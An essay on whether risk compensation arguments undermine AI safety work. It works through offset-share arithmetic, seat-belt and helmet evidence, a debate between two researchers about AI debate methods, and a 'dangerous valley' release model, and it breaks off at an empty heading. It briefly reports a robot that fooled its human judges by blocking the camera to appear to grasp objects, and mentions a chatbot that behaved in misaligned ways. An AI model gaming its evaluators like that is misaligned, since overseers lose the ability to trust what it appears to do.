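# Do risk compensation arguments prove too much against AI safety work?

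## What risk compensation is and how to measure an offset

Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, or made it seem safer. The standard example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster, and so loses some of the safety the brakes provided. Economists and traffic researchers have argued about the size of the effect since the 1970s, and the argument has spread to helmets, vaccines and face masks. More recently, some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether the effect applies to their work.

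Safety work is research or engineering that lowers the risk of an AI system at a given level of capability and deployment. Suppose researchers find a technique that halves the risk of a particular system. The developer had been holding back a more capable version because it seemed too dangerous, and now releases that version instead. The technique works, but the public may face the same risk as before, or a higher one. If this usually happens, safety work achieves much less than it seems to, and at worst does harm. The usual reply is that people could have made the same argument against seat belts.

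In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may be a real-life example of risk compensation. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Trammell did not measure this, and he told a reader that it wasn't obvious to him whether the effect is a big deal for AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of how the AI industry pursues safety, sounds surer. It mentions operators "who use safety technology to equalize their risk tolerance", but only in a parenthesis, with a single citation from 1992.

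Risk compensation need not be foolish. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes something very like it as a source of protection, because developers might adjust how they use a system to how safe it is, and so hold back while it is unsafe. Such developers will presumably hold back less once the system gets safer.

### The offset share

Measuring the loss takes three numbers. Call R0 the risk before the measure, R1 the risk with the measure if everyone goes on behaving as before, and R2 the risk once behaviour has changed. The measure promised a reduction of R0 − R1, and the change in behaviour took back R2 − R1. The offset share is what behaviour took back, divided by what the measure promised:

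offset share = (R2 − R1) / (R0 − R1)

Suppose a developer's planned system carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and a safety technique would reduce that to 1%. The developer uses the technique but releases a more capable system instead. If that system carries a 1.4% chance with the technique, the offset share is 0.4. This is a partial offset, and the risk is still lower than it would have been without the technique. If the chance is 2%, the share is 1, a full offset. If it is 3%, the share is 2, a more than full offset, and this is the only one of the three cases in which everyone would have been safer without the technique.

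The share can also fall below 0 if a measure makes people more careful. Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, mentions data pointing to this effect from earlier debates over driving and sexual behaviour, but he suspects that health-conscious people were simply more likely to adopt the protection.

"Risk" here has to mean expected harm, so that the severity of an accident counts as well as its likelihood. *AI Safety* (2024) has an example that shows why. A climber who would otherwise slip off a rock face at 4 feet puts chalk on her hands, gets much higher, and then falls from a height that may kill her. Anyone counting falls would find one fall either way. Measured in expected injury, the chalk has an offset share well above 1. (The example does assume that she is going to fall at some point, which is a lot to assume.)

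Nobody observes R1, because behaviour starts to shift as soon as people notice the measure. Someone has to estimate what would have happened if behaviour had stayed the same. Traffic researchers are used to making such estimates. Leonard Evans, in a text on the Science Serving Society website, defines the engineering effect of a change as the fraction by which it would alter safety if road users behaved exactly as before. If engineers estimate that a redesigned guardrail cuts a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%, that 10% is R0 − R1, and it excludes any change in how people drive. The corresponding estimates for AI systems are far rougher.

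Much of the older argument treated compensation as all or nothing. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the gains from safer cars. The theory of risk homeostasis holds that people return to a target level of risk after any safety measure, which implies an offset share of 1 every time. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) tested for a partial offset. Testers, with or without a surgical mask, stopped pedestrians in Paris to ask for directions, and observers recorded how close each pedestrian came. People stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer to a masked tester. In a virtual reality experiment with 64 participants, the distance shrank by 12 to 18%. To compare this compensation with the protection from the mask, the researchers put deliberately pessimistic values into a model of contagion. They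 assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people come 15 centimetres closer because of it. The mask still gave more protection than the shorter distance took away.

### How much extra use cancels a measure

There is a quick way to see how large a behavioural change would have to be. Suppose that a measure cuts the risk per use by a fraction e, and that total risk is proportional to the amount of use. After the measure each use carries (1 − e) of its old risk. If use then grows by a fraction g, total risk is (1 − e)(1 + g) times what it was at the start. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for g gives the break-even point:

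g = e / (1 − e)

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that wearing a seat belt lowers the risk of fatal injury by 45% for someone in the front seat of a passenger car. With e = 0.45, the formula gives 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Belted drivers would have to get into 82% more crashes before their own risk of death returned to its original level. In light trucks, where the agency estimates a 60% reduction, they would have to get into 150% more.

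Under the same assumptions, if use grows by a fraction g, the offset share is g(1 − e)/e, so we can easily calculate how much of the safety benefit a modest change in behaviour cancels.

| Cut in risk per use | Growth in use that cancels it | Share of the gain lost if use grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 45% (seat belt, car) | 82% | 12% |
| 60% (seat belt, light truck) | 150% | 7% |
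| 90% | 900% | 1% |

An increase in risk-taking that would barely reduce the value of a seat belt would cancel nearly all the benefit of a measure that cuts risk by a tenth. The technique in the opening example halves risk, so its break-even point is 100%. To cancel its benefit, the developer would have to release a system that, without the technique, would be twice as dangerous as the one it would otherwise have released.

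The result depends on the 45% estimate, which has stood since 1984 and which Kahane (2000) re-examined for the agency in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*. People who buckle up may also drive more carefully, so a plain comparison of belted and unbelted people could attribute the effects of their caution to the belt. Comparing two people in the same crash avoids this problem. In American fatal crashes from 1977 to 1985 where neither front occupant wore a belt, nearly equal numbers of drivers (16,503) and passengers (16,786) died. Where only the driver wore one, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died. This implies that belts reduced deaths by about 50% for drivers, and the same method gives about 41% for front passengers.

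After states began to fine people for not wearing belts, unbelted survivors had a reason to tell the police that they had been wearing one, and estimates for cars rose to 55%. Kahane corrected for this and got 45% again, though NHTSA still warns that over-reported belt use exaggerates the benefit. The correction matters because an estimate of 55% would put the break-even point at 122%. NHTSA's range runs from 40%, where the break-even point is 67%, to 50%, where it is 100%.

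However, the 82% assumes that the extra crashes are no worse than the old ones, because the 45% compares people in crashes of the same severity. Drivers who compensate by going faster will have worse crashes as well as more of them, so they would break even at a smaller increase in crashes.

Ioannidis did the same calculation for vaccines, and his results match the formula where infection is rare. A vaccine with an efficacy of 0.6 loses all its benefit to the vaccinated person if exposure rises 2.5-fold, and one with an efficacy of 0.8 does so if exposure rises about fivefold. Where infection is common, risk no longer rises in proportion to exposure, because a person who would probably have caught the virus anyway cannot become many times more likely to catch it. His model treats 80% of the people who get the 0.8 vaccine as immune however much they mix, so if 20% or more would have caught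 the virus without it, no amount of mixing can cancel the benefit. He adds that real immunity may weaken under heavy exposure, in which case a smaller rise in exposure would cancel the benefit than his model predicts.

With AI, "use" has to cover everything a developer might increase, including capability, and there is no good reason to expect risk to rise in proportion to capability. If risk rises faster than capability, a fairly small increase in capability could reach the break-even point.

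### Other ways safety work can disappoint

Trammell distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which others do less safety work because someone else has done it. For example, a developer might cancel its own monitoring tool after a university group publishes a good one. The developer's next system is no more capable than it would have been, but the world has gained less safety than the university group thinks. The remedy also differs, since someone worried about crowding out should look for work that nobody else was going to do. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that work on the most capable future systems may qualify.

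Safety research can also advance capabilities directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness, which some people regard as a safety goal, although making a model more truthful predictably tends to make it more capable. The paper recommends that researchers report such side effects alongside their safety results. RLHF may involve both this effect and risk compensation, because it may have helped developers build more advanced models in the first place. One way to tell the two effects apart is to ask what would have happened if the developer had never noticed the gain in safety. The boost to capabilities would remain, but the developer would not have taken more risk in response to the safety gain.

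A weak safety measure can also displace a stronger one. For example, a legislature that is about to require outside testing of AI systems might drop the bill because developers have adopted a voluntary filter. If the filter lowers risk a little and nobody builds anything more dangerous, a before-and-after comparison finds an offset share of 0. To find the loss, one has to compare the filter with the testing it replaced. Such displacement is most likely when the weak measure looks strong. A commenter on Trammell's essay made a related point about "safety-washing", arguing that when people greatly overestimate how much a project has cut risk, correcting them may be worth the effort.

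Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. As Aranguren and colleagues point out, health researchers often use "risk compensation" for any case where adopting one precaution leads people to relax another, and talking at closer range while masked fits both descriptions.

### Constant risk and who gains from it

A safety measure can be valuable even when a full offset leaves risk unchanged. When a driver with better brakes goes faster, the added safety is, in the words of *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, "converted into another benefit", in this case an earlier arrival. He could have kept to his old speed and had the lower risk, but he preferred to save time. As long as he judges the brakes correctly, he is better off by his own standards. If he overrates them, he takes more risk than he intended.

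Other people may get none of this gain. Suppose that belted drivers have 20% more crashes of every kind. A driver's own risk of death is then 0.55 × 1.2, or 66% of its old level, still a large improvement. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so a pedestrian's risk rises by 20% with no gain to offset. For the same reason, Ioannidis considers the vaccinated person separately from those whom that person might infect.

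AI developers are in a position somewhat like the driver's. A developer that turns a safety gain into a more capable product collects the revenue, and its customers get a better tool. Any risk of catastrophe also falls on people who never used the product. Some of them may benefit anyway, for instance through better medicine, but the developer made the trade without asking them.

### What "proves too much" means

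An argument proves too much if its premises would also establish something known to be false. *Proving Too Much* (Scott Alexander, 2013) gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either, since nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence. Almost everyone thinks that disbelief is reasonable, so something must be wrong with the argument.

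A reader commented under *Proving Too Much* that accusing an argument of proving too much shows that it has a flaw, but not where the flaw is. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by the charge: one of the premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, or the premises give the conclusion some support but don't settle it. The third is much the mildest criticism, and the conclusion may still be true.

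The charge that an argument proves too much also depends on the two cases being alike. Someone who thinks we should expect different evidence for God than for Bigfoot will not be persuaded by the comparison. A critic of the claim that risk compensation cancels AI safety work therefore needs an example of a safety measure that clearly succeeded even though the same premises predicted it would fail. The critic also needs some reason to think that AI developers respond to added safety the way that measure's users did.

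## The case that the argument proves too much

In 2024, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made the clearest statement of this charge about AI, using seat belts as his example. He made it in the comments under a paper he had co-written on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that people could use debate to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

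A commenter, Joe Collman, asked why such research should make anyone safer (his side of the exchange is in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He expected that before the research produced a method that works, it would produce one that looks good to many people and fails catastrophically. He thought debate might remove some kinds of failure, but that confidence in it could lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

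Collman said that this was a general consideration, not an argument against all safety work, but Shah couldn't see why it wouldn't be one. Some dangerous failures will remain after any piece of safety work, so if that is a reason to leave the others unsolved, it is a reason never to solve any. He thought the reasoning worked only if catastrophe was certain. If catastrophe is only possible, removing some of its causes makes it less likely. He granted that risk compensation could still make the work harmful overall, but he expected anyone who thought so to argue for it.

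Collman replied that he was only saying catastrophe might happen, and wasn't telling people to stop. He wanted risk compensation to be a large factor in deciding which safety work to do. Shah asked whether safety work in many other fields had mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced risk and, if so, what made AI different. He said that the argument as it stood "implies that most safety work in most previous fields was net negative", which seemed clearly wrong to him.

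Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. In most fields, the people who worked on safety gave little thought to risk compensation.
2. Risk fell anyway, and most of their work did more good than harm.
3. The reasons for expecting risk compensation in AI are general. People take more risk when they feel safer, and every safety measure leaves some dangers in place. This is as true of cars and medicines as of AI.
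4. If these reasons were enough to show that AI safety work does more harm than good, they would show the same about most earlier safety work.
5. Most earlier safety work did more good than harm, so the reasons are not enough.

The claim that safety workers ignored risk compensation is the least well supported of these. Shah said he hadn't looked into it and was only betting that it was true of seat belts. Collman agreed that it was usually true. But cars are a doubtful example, since Tim Requarth reports in Slate's *Risk compensation* (2021) that some experts worried as early as the 1940s that safer roads and cars would merely cause riskier driving. This weakens the argument only a little, because if seat belts worked even though people had raised the worry, the general reasons for expecting them to fail were still not good enough.

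Shah therefore doesn't spend much time thinking about risk compensation. That goes further than the five steps alone support. They show that some general reasons fail to prove AI safety work harmful, but not how much of its benefit people will offset by taking more risks. To ignore that question, one also has to expect AI to turn out roughly as the earlier fields did, which means treating them as a good reference class (the set of past cases used to predict a new one). Shah accepts that reference classes are often terrible guides to the future, but he thinks reasoning from first principles is often worse.

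### Why the starting probability should be low

Shah also put a low prior on the idea that risk compensation is a reason to give up safety work, meaning that he thought it unlikely before looking at the details of the case. He didn't say where his prior came from, but the record of past safety measures is the obvious source for one.

Suppose that changes in behaviour wholly cancelled one past measure in twenty. Someone who knows nothing else about a new measure should then put the chance of a full offset at about 5%. Hearing that people take more risk when they feel safer shouldn't move that number, because people did so with the nineteen successful measures too. It would be different if the one failure had some unusual feature that only one of the nineteen successes shared. Of the two measures with that feature, one failed, so a new measure with the same feature has something like a 50%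 chance of failing. (Nobody should put much weight on a sample of two, but the estimate should clearly go up.)

We can state the charge of proving too much in terms of probability. If a reason for pessimism applied equally to the successes and the failures, it is not evidence about whether AI safety work will succeed or fail.

### Separating risk compensation from opportunity cost

Collman worried in part that weak safety measures would replace strong ones. Shah called this an argument about opportunity cost, which he distinguished from risk compensation.

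Collman didn't accept the division. He argued that failing to push for stronger measures or international coordination is itself risky, and that people may not push for them because they think the risk has fallen. Shah replied that he thought the causal link from lower perceived risk to these failures was very weak.

The history of seat belts is much better evidence against risk compensation in the narrow sense than against Collman's wider version. If belts halved the deaths they were meant to prevent, drivers evidently didn't cancel the benefit by driving less carefully. But the same figures don't show whether belts delayed something better, such as lower speed limits.

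Shah had a separate answer to the wider version, which was that the stronger measures were unlikely anyway. He put the chance of a complete ban on research at the frontier of AI below 5%, and said it should probably be below 1%. We can work out what that implies. Let p be the chance of getting the strong measure if nobody pursues the weak one, s the fraction of the risk that the strong measure would remove, and w the fraction that the weak measure removes. Now assume the worst, that pursuing the weak measure destroys all hope of the strong one. The weak measure is still worth having if

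w > p × s

If a ban would remove all the risk, the weak measure needs to remove more than 5% of the risk when p is 5%, and more than 1% when p is 1%.

That is a low threshold, but Collman doubts that debate would meet it. Shah had listed the relevant factors as people's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, the time left, and the feasibility of the stronger measure. Collman complained that this list left out how much safety each measure provides, and he suspected that Shah expected much more from debate than he did. A ban is also an extreme example. Shah said that his probability depended hugely on which stronger measure was meant, and a requirement for outside testing, for example, might be far more likely.

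### The reversal test

Shah's remaining point was a thought experiment in which all work on building safe AI stopped today. If lower perceived risk leads people to act more dangerously, higher perceived risk should lead them to act more safely. By that logic, stopping safety work should slow AI development, but Shah thought it would have very little effect on how fast the world pushed ahead with capabilities. If he is right, it is hard to see how more safety work would speed developers up.

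Developers can compensate for added safety only if danger was holding them back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made the same point, arguing that without "meaningful restraint" there is no compensation effect and safety work is purely good. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time of writing, but thought it could realistically emerge later. If it did, the answer to Shah's question could change, because a technique published while developers are racing ahead will still be available once they have become cautious.

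Stopping the work is also different from losing its results. If every safety researcher resigned tomorrow, developers would still have RLHF and everything else the field has produced, and they might feel as safe as before. A closer reversal would be to imagine that RLHF had never existed, and in that world developers might well have released less. Shah thought that something like RLHF was always going to arrive and that only the timing was uncertain.

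Collman agreed with Shah's answer about the world as a whole but thought the question was too coarse. He never expected reckless developers to respond to perceived risk. He was concerned with the people who would make the key decisions in worlds with a good chance of surviving, and he presumably expects them to be more careful. A test of total speed could miss an effect on them.

Barry Pless, an injury researcher and emeritus professor of paediatrics and epidemiology at McGill University, had already made a similar demand in 2016. He argued that if risk compensation were true, it should work in both directions, so that people without a safety measure would behave more cautiously. The repeal of American motorcycle helmet laws came close to an experimental test of this. According to Slate, every state except California required helmets in 1975, but 28 states then repealed their laws and motorcycle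 deaths rose sharply. If riders without helmets had become careful enough to make up for the lost protection, the repeals should not have raised deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* estimates the yearly deaths caused by weak helmet laws, which range from 182 in 1976 to 673 in 2021. The calculation assumes that a helmet cuts a rider's risk of death by 37%, so it doesn't independently test risk compensation. If riders slowed down because they weren't wearing helmets, the estimate would miss this unless the research behind the 37% had accounted for it. By the formula for seat belts, a 37% reduction means that helmeted riders would have to get into about 59% more crashes of the same severity to lose the whole benefit.

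### Older complaints about this kind of reasoning

The economist Albert Hirschman described a much wider family of such arguments in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book on the history of arguments against reform. The "perversity thesis" is the claim that a reform worsens the problem it was supposed to solve, and the "futility thesis" is the claim that it changes nothing. For a safety measure, futility means an offset share of 1 and perversity means an offset share above 1. The two claims can't both be true of the same measure, although either would be a reason not to bother with it.

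Requarth's Slate essay applies the perversity thesis to risk compensation. He thinks the idea of risk compensation has persisted despite so many poor results because it is politically useful. Economists who disliked regulation could use it to end a discussion before anyone looked at the data, because if people offset every safety measure by definition, no measure is worth considering. People who opposed contraception and vaccination on moral grounds found it useful too. In 2005 a member of the US government's vaccine advisory committee passed on the worry that vaccinating people against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, might lead to more sexual behaviour, but later research found no increase.

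Requarth accepts that people may respond to added safety, for example by spending a little more time out of the house when they wear masks. But he argues that this effect occurs in individuals and "rarely, if ever, fully offsets" what society gains from an effective measure.

His political diagnosis doesn't transfer well to AI. Collman wants stronger safety measures and more international coordination, which is close to the opposite of what opponents of helmet laws wanted. Even in the helmet case, the influence of risk compensation is hard to establish. The motorcycle associations objected mainly that the laws infringed personal liberty, and one of the claims Requarth mentions, that helmets increase neck injuries, is about anatomy rather than behaviour. A bad motive also wouldn't make an argument false. The record of failed predictions does carry over to AI. People warned that one measure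 after another would backfire and were usually wrong, which is a good reason for the low prior that Shah recommended.

Pless was blunter in his 2016 commentary. Some twenty years after debating Gerald Wilde, the psychologist behind risk homeostasis, he thought risk compensation was no longer worth arguing about. He complained that opponents of helmet laws used it as a smokescreen and that policymakers used it to avoid hard decisions. His main evidence was the long fall in deaths from injury, which he thought could not have happened if people always returned to their old level of risk.

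He had also looked for compensation himself. *Risk-compensation behavior in children* (2006) drew on interviews with 394 injured children, 235 of whom had been using protective equipment when they were hurt. After adjusting for age, sex, personality and type of activity, Pless and his colleagues found no association between the equipment and signs of risk-taking. But because every child in the study had been hurt, it couldn't show whether the equipment changed how often children get hurt.

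The difference between partial and complete compensation matters here. Falling death rates are a serious problem for the claim that people always return to their old level of risk, but they are consistent with drivers taking back a fifth of the benefit of a seat belt. Pless used "risk compensation" and "risk homeostasis" as names for a single theory, and said he failed to see why the difference mattered to the debate.

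### How far the objection reaches

One well-measured success refutes the claim that risk compensation always cancels safety gains. Many successes also undermine the more modest claim that we should expect a full offset unless someone shows otherwise. Anyone who opposes AI safety work on either ground has to explain why seat belts and helmets saved lives.

Collman's request that researchers consider risk compensation when choosing projects is much harder to dismiss in this way. Suppose that, if behaviour stayed the same, one project would cut risk by 30% and another by 20%, but the first has an offset share of 0.6 and the second 0.1. After compensation, the first cuts risk by 12% and the second by 18%. Both are worth doing, as the history of safety would lead us to expect, but a researcher who ignored compensation would pick the first, which reduces risk less. Shah accepts that the effect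 exists and can even make safety work harmful, but doubts that it is large enough to change decisions about the work researchers typically do. Whether he is right depends on the size of offsets in AI, which evidence about seat belts can't establish by itself.

Some arguments rest on something true of AI and false of cars. The seat belt example doesn't refute these, because their premises don't apply to seat belts. Collman held a position of this kind. In another discussion he guessed that most technical AI safety work is net negative in expectation, and he believes that catastrophe is very likely without impressive international coordination. Shah didn't believe that technical work needs such coordination to avert catastrophe. But he agreed that if it does, a lot of it, including his own work on debate, looks net negative because it reduces the will to coordinate.

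To predict anything about AI from the history of safety, the critic therefore needs two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that past offsets were only partial, which a fall in deaths doesn't prove. Suppose yearly deaths drop from 100 to 60 after a safety measure that was expected to save 20 lives, in a period when better hospitals saved 40. The hospitals account for the whole drop, so changes in behaviour have cancelled the measure's entire benefit. Pless acknowledged that many other factors were probably at work in the decline he described, though he thought safety measures most likely deserved the credit. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, a BMJ analysis, is more cautious. It treats the decline in crash deaths as hard to reconcile with accounts of riskier driving but allows that partial compensation might occur under some conditions. The choice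 of cases also matters. Seat belts come to mind because they worked, and a list of measures that people abandoned might look worse.

The critic also needs evidence that the past cases resemble AI in the ways that affect the offset. Collman gave Shah a long list of differences, including that developers can build AI systems without understanding them and that a single failure could be unrecoverable. Shah answered that none of these explained why compensation should be large. That is a fair objection, because a technology can be far more dangerous than cars without its developers being any more inclined to offset a gain in safety by taking more risk. Collman replied that safety work on AI may lower the risk people perceive by much more than it lowers the actual risk. If so, developers could add more risk than the safety work removed without ever deciding to accept more danger.

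## The case that AI differs from seat belts

Collman accepted that seat belts worked and agreed with Shah that the reasons for expecting risk compensation are general, but he thought they lead to a different result in AI. He was referring to unrecoverable catastrophes, mainly those in which people lose control of an AI system. For a moderate disaster caused by misuse, he considered the record of other fields a much more reasonable guide, and he expected research on debate to do good there. He was much more confident that the question mattered than that his answer was correct.

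### How AI differs from cars

Car makers know fairly well how a car works, but AI developers train a system on large amounts of data and understand the result much less well. Collman thinks people are used to builders understanding what they build, and that this misleads them about AI. An engineer who knows a system as well as anyone will tend to feel that she understands it, though perhaps nobody does. If she isn't afraid, she may conclude that there is probably nothing to fear. She may also treat the list of known problems as complete. Management practices and regulations rest on the same assumption, which is hard to correct because nobody states it.

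The systems that worry him most are also very general, so they could fail in many ways. Each new generation can solve kinds of problems that the previous one couldn't, whereas a new car is much like the old one. Surprises in driving usually come from outside the car, such as a tree across the road, but with AI they may come from the system itself.

Drivers and car makers also learn from accidents. If better brakes make people overconfident, the crashes will show up in the statistics, and engineers can change the brakes and drivers can trust them less. An AI failure that nobody could recover from would leave no chance to make such corrections. Collman accepts that developers get this kind of feedback on some failures. For instance, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice will attract complaints. But fixing the failures that attract complaints may do little to prevent a rare and much worse one,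 and a developer could easily take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system is safe.

AI also differs from seat belts in how much depends on the least careful developer. Collman refers to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several groups decides what happens because any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is about 40%. Collman said he would be much less worried about debate if everyone who used it were at least as cautious as Shah.

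This is in slight tension with his focus on futures in which someone has constrained the most reckless organisations. The remaining developers are intelligent and fairly careful but somewhat overconfident, and he thinks they might trust a technique like debate even though it won't work.

Finally, Collman is concerned with how developers and governments react. He says the right comparison is with how car designers and regulators behaved once seat belts existed, though he doesn't claim that belts did harm in this way either. Officials who see several companies' safety teams working on one technique may assume that experts expect it to be good enough. The researchers may privately doubt it but see no hope of getting anything stronger adopted. Collman wants researchers who think this to say so loudly. It isn't obvious that regulators would compensate more than drivers do, though, because regulators,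 unlike drivers, can demand an independent test before relaxing a rule.

### When perceived risk falls further than actual risk

Shah objects that none of this shows compensation will be large. That objection still needs an answer, since not understanding a technology could just as well make people timid. Collman answers that perceived risk may fall much further than actual risk, because researchers work on the dangers they know about and leave the hidden ones in place.

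For example, suppose each use of a system carries 10 units of risk, but the developer knows about only 4 and believes there are no others. Researchers then remove 2 of the known units. Actual risk per use has fallen from 10 to 8, or 20%, but the developer believes it has fallen from 4 to 2, or 50%.

If the developer now doubles its use of the system, it expects total risk to stay at its starting level (0.5 × 2 = 1.0), but risk actually rises to 1.6 times that level (0.8 × 2). A more cautious developer that raises use by half expects total risk to fall to 0.75 times the starting level, but it rises to 1.2 times that level.

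| Growth in use | Total risk the developer expects (original = 1) | Actual total risk | Offset share the developer expects | Actual offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |

The developer that raised use by half meant to keep half of the safety gain. It ended up with more risk than if the researchers had done nothing. (Low-tar cigarettes, which seemed safer than they were, are an older example of the same kind of mistake.)

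The actual offset share is four times the expected one in every row, and we can work out this multiplier for other cases. Let a be the actual cut in risk per use and b the cut that the developer believes in. Then

actual offset share = expected offset share × b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the multiplier is 4. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, it is only 1.5. In that second case, a developer that intends to give up half of the safety gain loses three quarters of it, but everyone is still safer than before. Collman's answer therefore requires a large misjudgement, or a smaller one combined with a strong response. Otherwise, the offset is only partial.

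The argument works only if the developer also mistakes the risks it knows about for the total. A developer that suspected the other 6 units were there would correctly see risk fall from 10 to 8. Developers may overestimate some dangers, but Collman doesn't expect the errors to cancel, because being too careful around fire won't stop anyone from drowning. This comparison is weaker when the decision is whether to release a system, because a developer that holds a system back out of an exaggerated fear of misuse also protects the public from most of its hidden faults. But that protection is accidental, and it ends as soon as research shows that the fear was exaggerated.

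In at least one real case, training produced only the appearance of success. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper on how work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) might backfire, describes a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made the judges think it was grasping the object.

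A technique can also work well on today's systems and fail on more capable ones. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that behaved in blatantly misaligned ways. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with RLHF, but that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The chatbot made many more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm, whereas a well-behaved one might have given people false confidence about later systems. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much more careful the chatbot made anyone.

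They propose leaving the technique in place and correcting the belief. They want outside auditors to check how well aligned a system is, and researchers to say whether a method should still work on more capable systems. They also want developers to keep the ability to withdraw or restrict a system after release, which would restore some of the feedback that Collman thinks is missing.

Collman prefers research that uncovers failures. If researchers found 3 of the 6 hidden units and fixed none, the developer would raise its estimate from 4 to 7 and have reason to be more careful. He still sees a danger that people will fix each concrete problem they find and leave the underlying cause alone. His objection to the more usual kind of research depends on circumstances. If there were 25 years to get things right, he would probably be keen on most hands-on technical approaches, including debate.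 He would accept even a plan with a 5% chance of success if, in the other 95% of cases, people noticed that it wasn't working and changed course.

### When safety decides whether a system is released

A developer that judges risk correctly can still respond to safety work in a way that leaves the public worse off. This can happen when a system's safety determines whether the developer releases it.

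Nathan Barnard made this kind of argument in a 2022 post, using the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell the robot at a profit until it was made safe. Barnard points out that "capability" can mean either what a system can do or how well people can use it to get what they want. Safety research improves the second almost by definition, so it can lead a company to release a powerful system earlier, or to release one it would otherwise have abandoned.

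That isn't enough to make the research harmful. A drug company can't sell a medicine that poisons too many patients, so research that makes the medicine less toxic also brings its sale forward. Few people would call that research a mistake. If the argument against safety work were only that it leads to a release, it would prove too much, as Shah said of the simpler version.

Barnard adds that the people who decide on release may accept far more risk than they should. They may underestimate the danger to themselves, perhaps because no major AI disaster has happened by then. Or they may judge it correctly but ignore most of the harm to others, which could include human extinction.

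Barnard also thinks a lot depends on whether safety comes by degrees. If each advance removes a bit more of the danger from the most powerful systems, it has some value even when it also hastens their release. But safety might be all or nothing. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes 100 years of researchers' time (the figure is invented). Going from 10 years to 20 wouldn't prevent it, but might make weaker systems reliable enough to sell and so encourage companies to build stronger ones. Going from 95 to 105 would prevent it. According to Barnard, the worst case for safety research is one where safety is all or nothing and the problem is very hard, but the people in charge don't realise how hard it is.

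Barnard thought the research should continue while its value is uncertain, because it is much easier to end a research programme than to start one. He also noted that companies have strong reasons to do the safety research their products need. An outsider who does it for them may not speed up the product's release by much, but the company can then spend the money it saved on making its systems more capable.

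### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues set out the part of this argument that concerns harm to others by describing three levels of alignment. When alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer won't release the system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. When alignment is very good, the developer releases it and the public is mostly safe. The middle level is a "dangerous valley", where release is worth the risk for the developer but not for society.

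Another set of invented numbers shows when safety work leads into the valley. Suppose releasing a system is worth 1 unit to its developer and 2 units to society as a whole, while in a catastrophe the developer would lose 10 units and society would lose 200. The developer gains from release if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 10%, where the developer gains from release and society loses.

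If a technique lowers the chance from 15% to 5%, the developer releases a system it had been holding back, and society goes from no gain or loss to an expected loss of 8 units (200 × 0.05, less the benefit of 2). If the chance had started at 8%, the developer would have released the system anyway, and lowering the chance to 5% would reduce society's expected loss from 14 units to 8. Whether reaching 5% harms or helps society therefore depends only on whether the developer had been holding the system back.

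Guest and colleagues call this an example of risk compensation, but the offset share can't measure it. In the case that starts at 15%, the public faced no risk from the unreleased system, so the technique had no risk to reduce and the formula divides by zero. Seat belts don't have this problem, because people were already driving without them.

Further safety work can get society out of the valley. In the example, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% turns an expected loss of 8 units into a gain of 1. But the developer won't wait for that work, so Guest and colleagues recommend licences that would let a regulator block a release. If the regulator refused anything above 1%, a technique that cut the risk to 5% would not lead to a release but would still count as progress. They also suggest restricting access to very large computing clusters, better protection against the theft of models, and a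 "windfall clause" under which developers would share out profits above a very high threshold.

The argument thus holds only if safety concerns are holding a developer back, safety improves only partway, and no outside authority has a stricter standard. Guest and colleagues don't assume that these conditions usually hold. They list the valley third among four ways alignment work might backfire, in rough order of expected harm, though they didn't try to rank them rigorously. They expect that institutions can deal with all four well enough that supporting alignment work is highly beneficial.

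However, a regulator can only refuse a release because of dangers it knows about. The developer in the valley knows roughly how large the risk is and passes that risk on to other people. If neither the developer nor the regulator can see the danger, moving the threshold won't help.

### Problems that leaders can see and problems they can't

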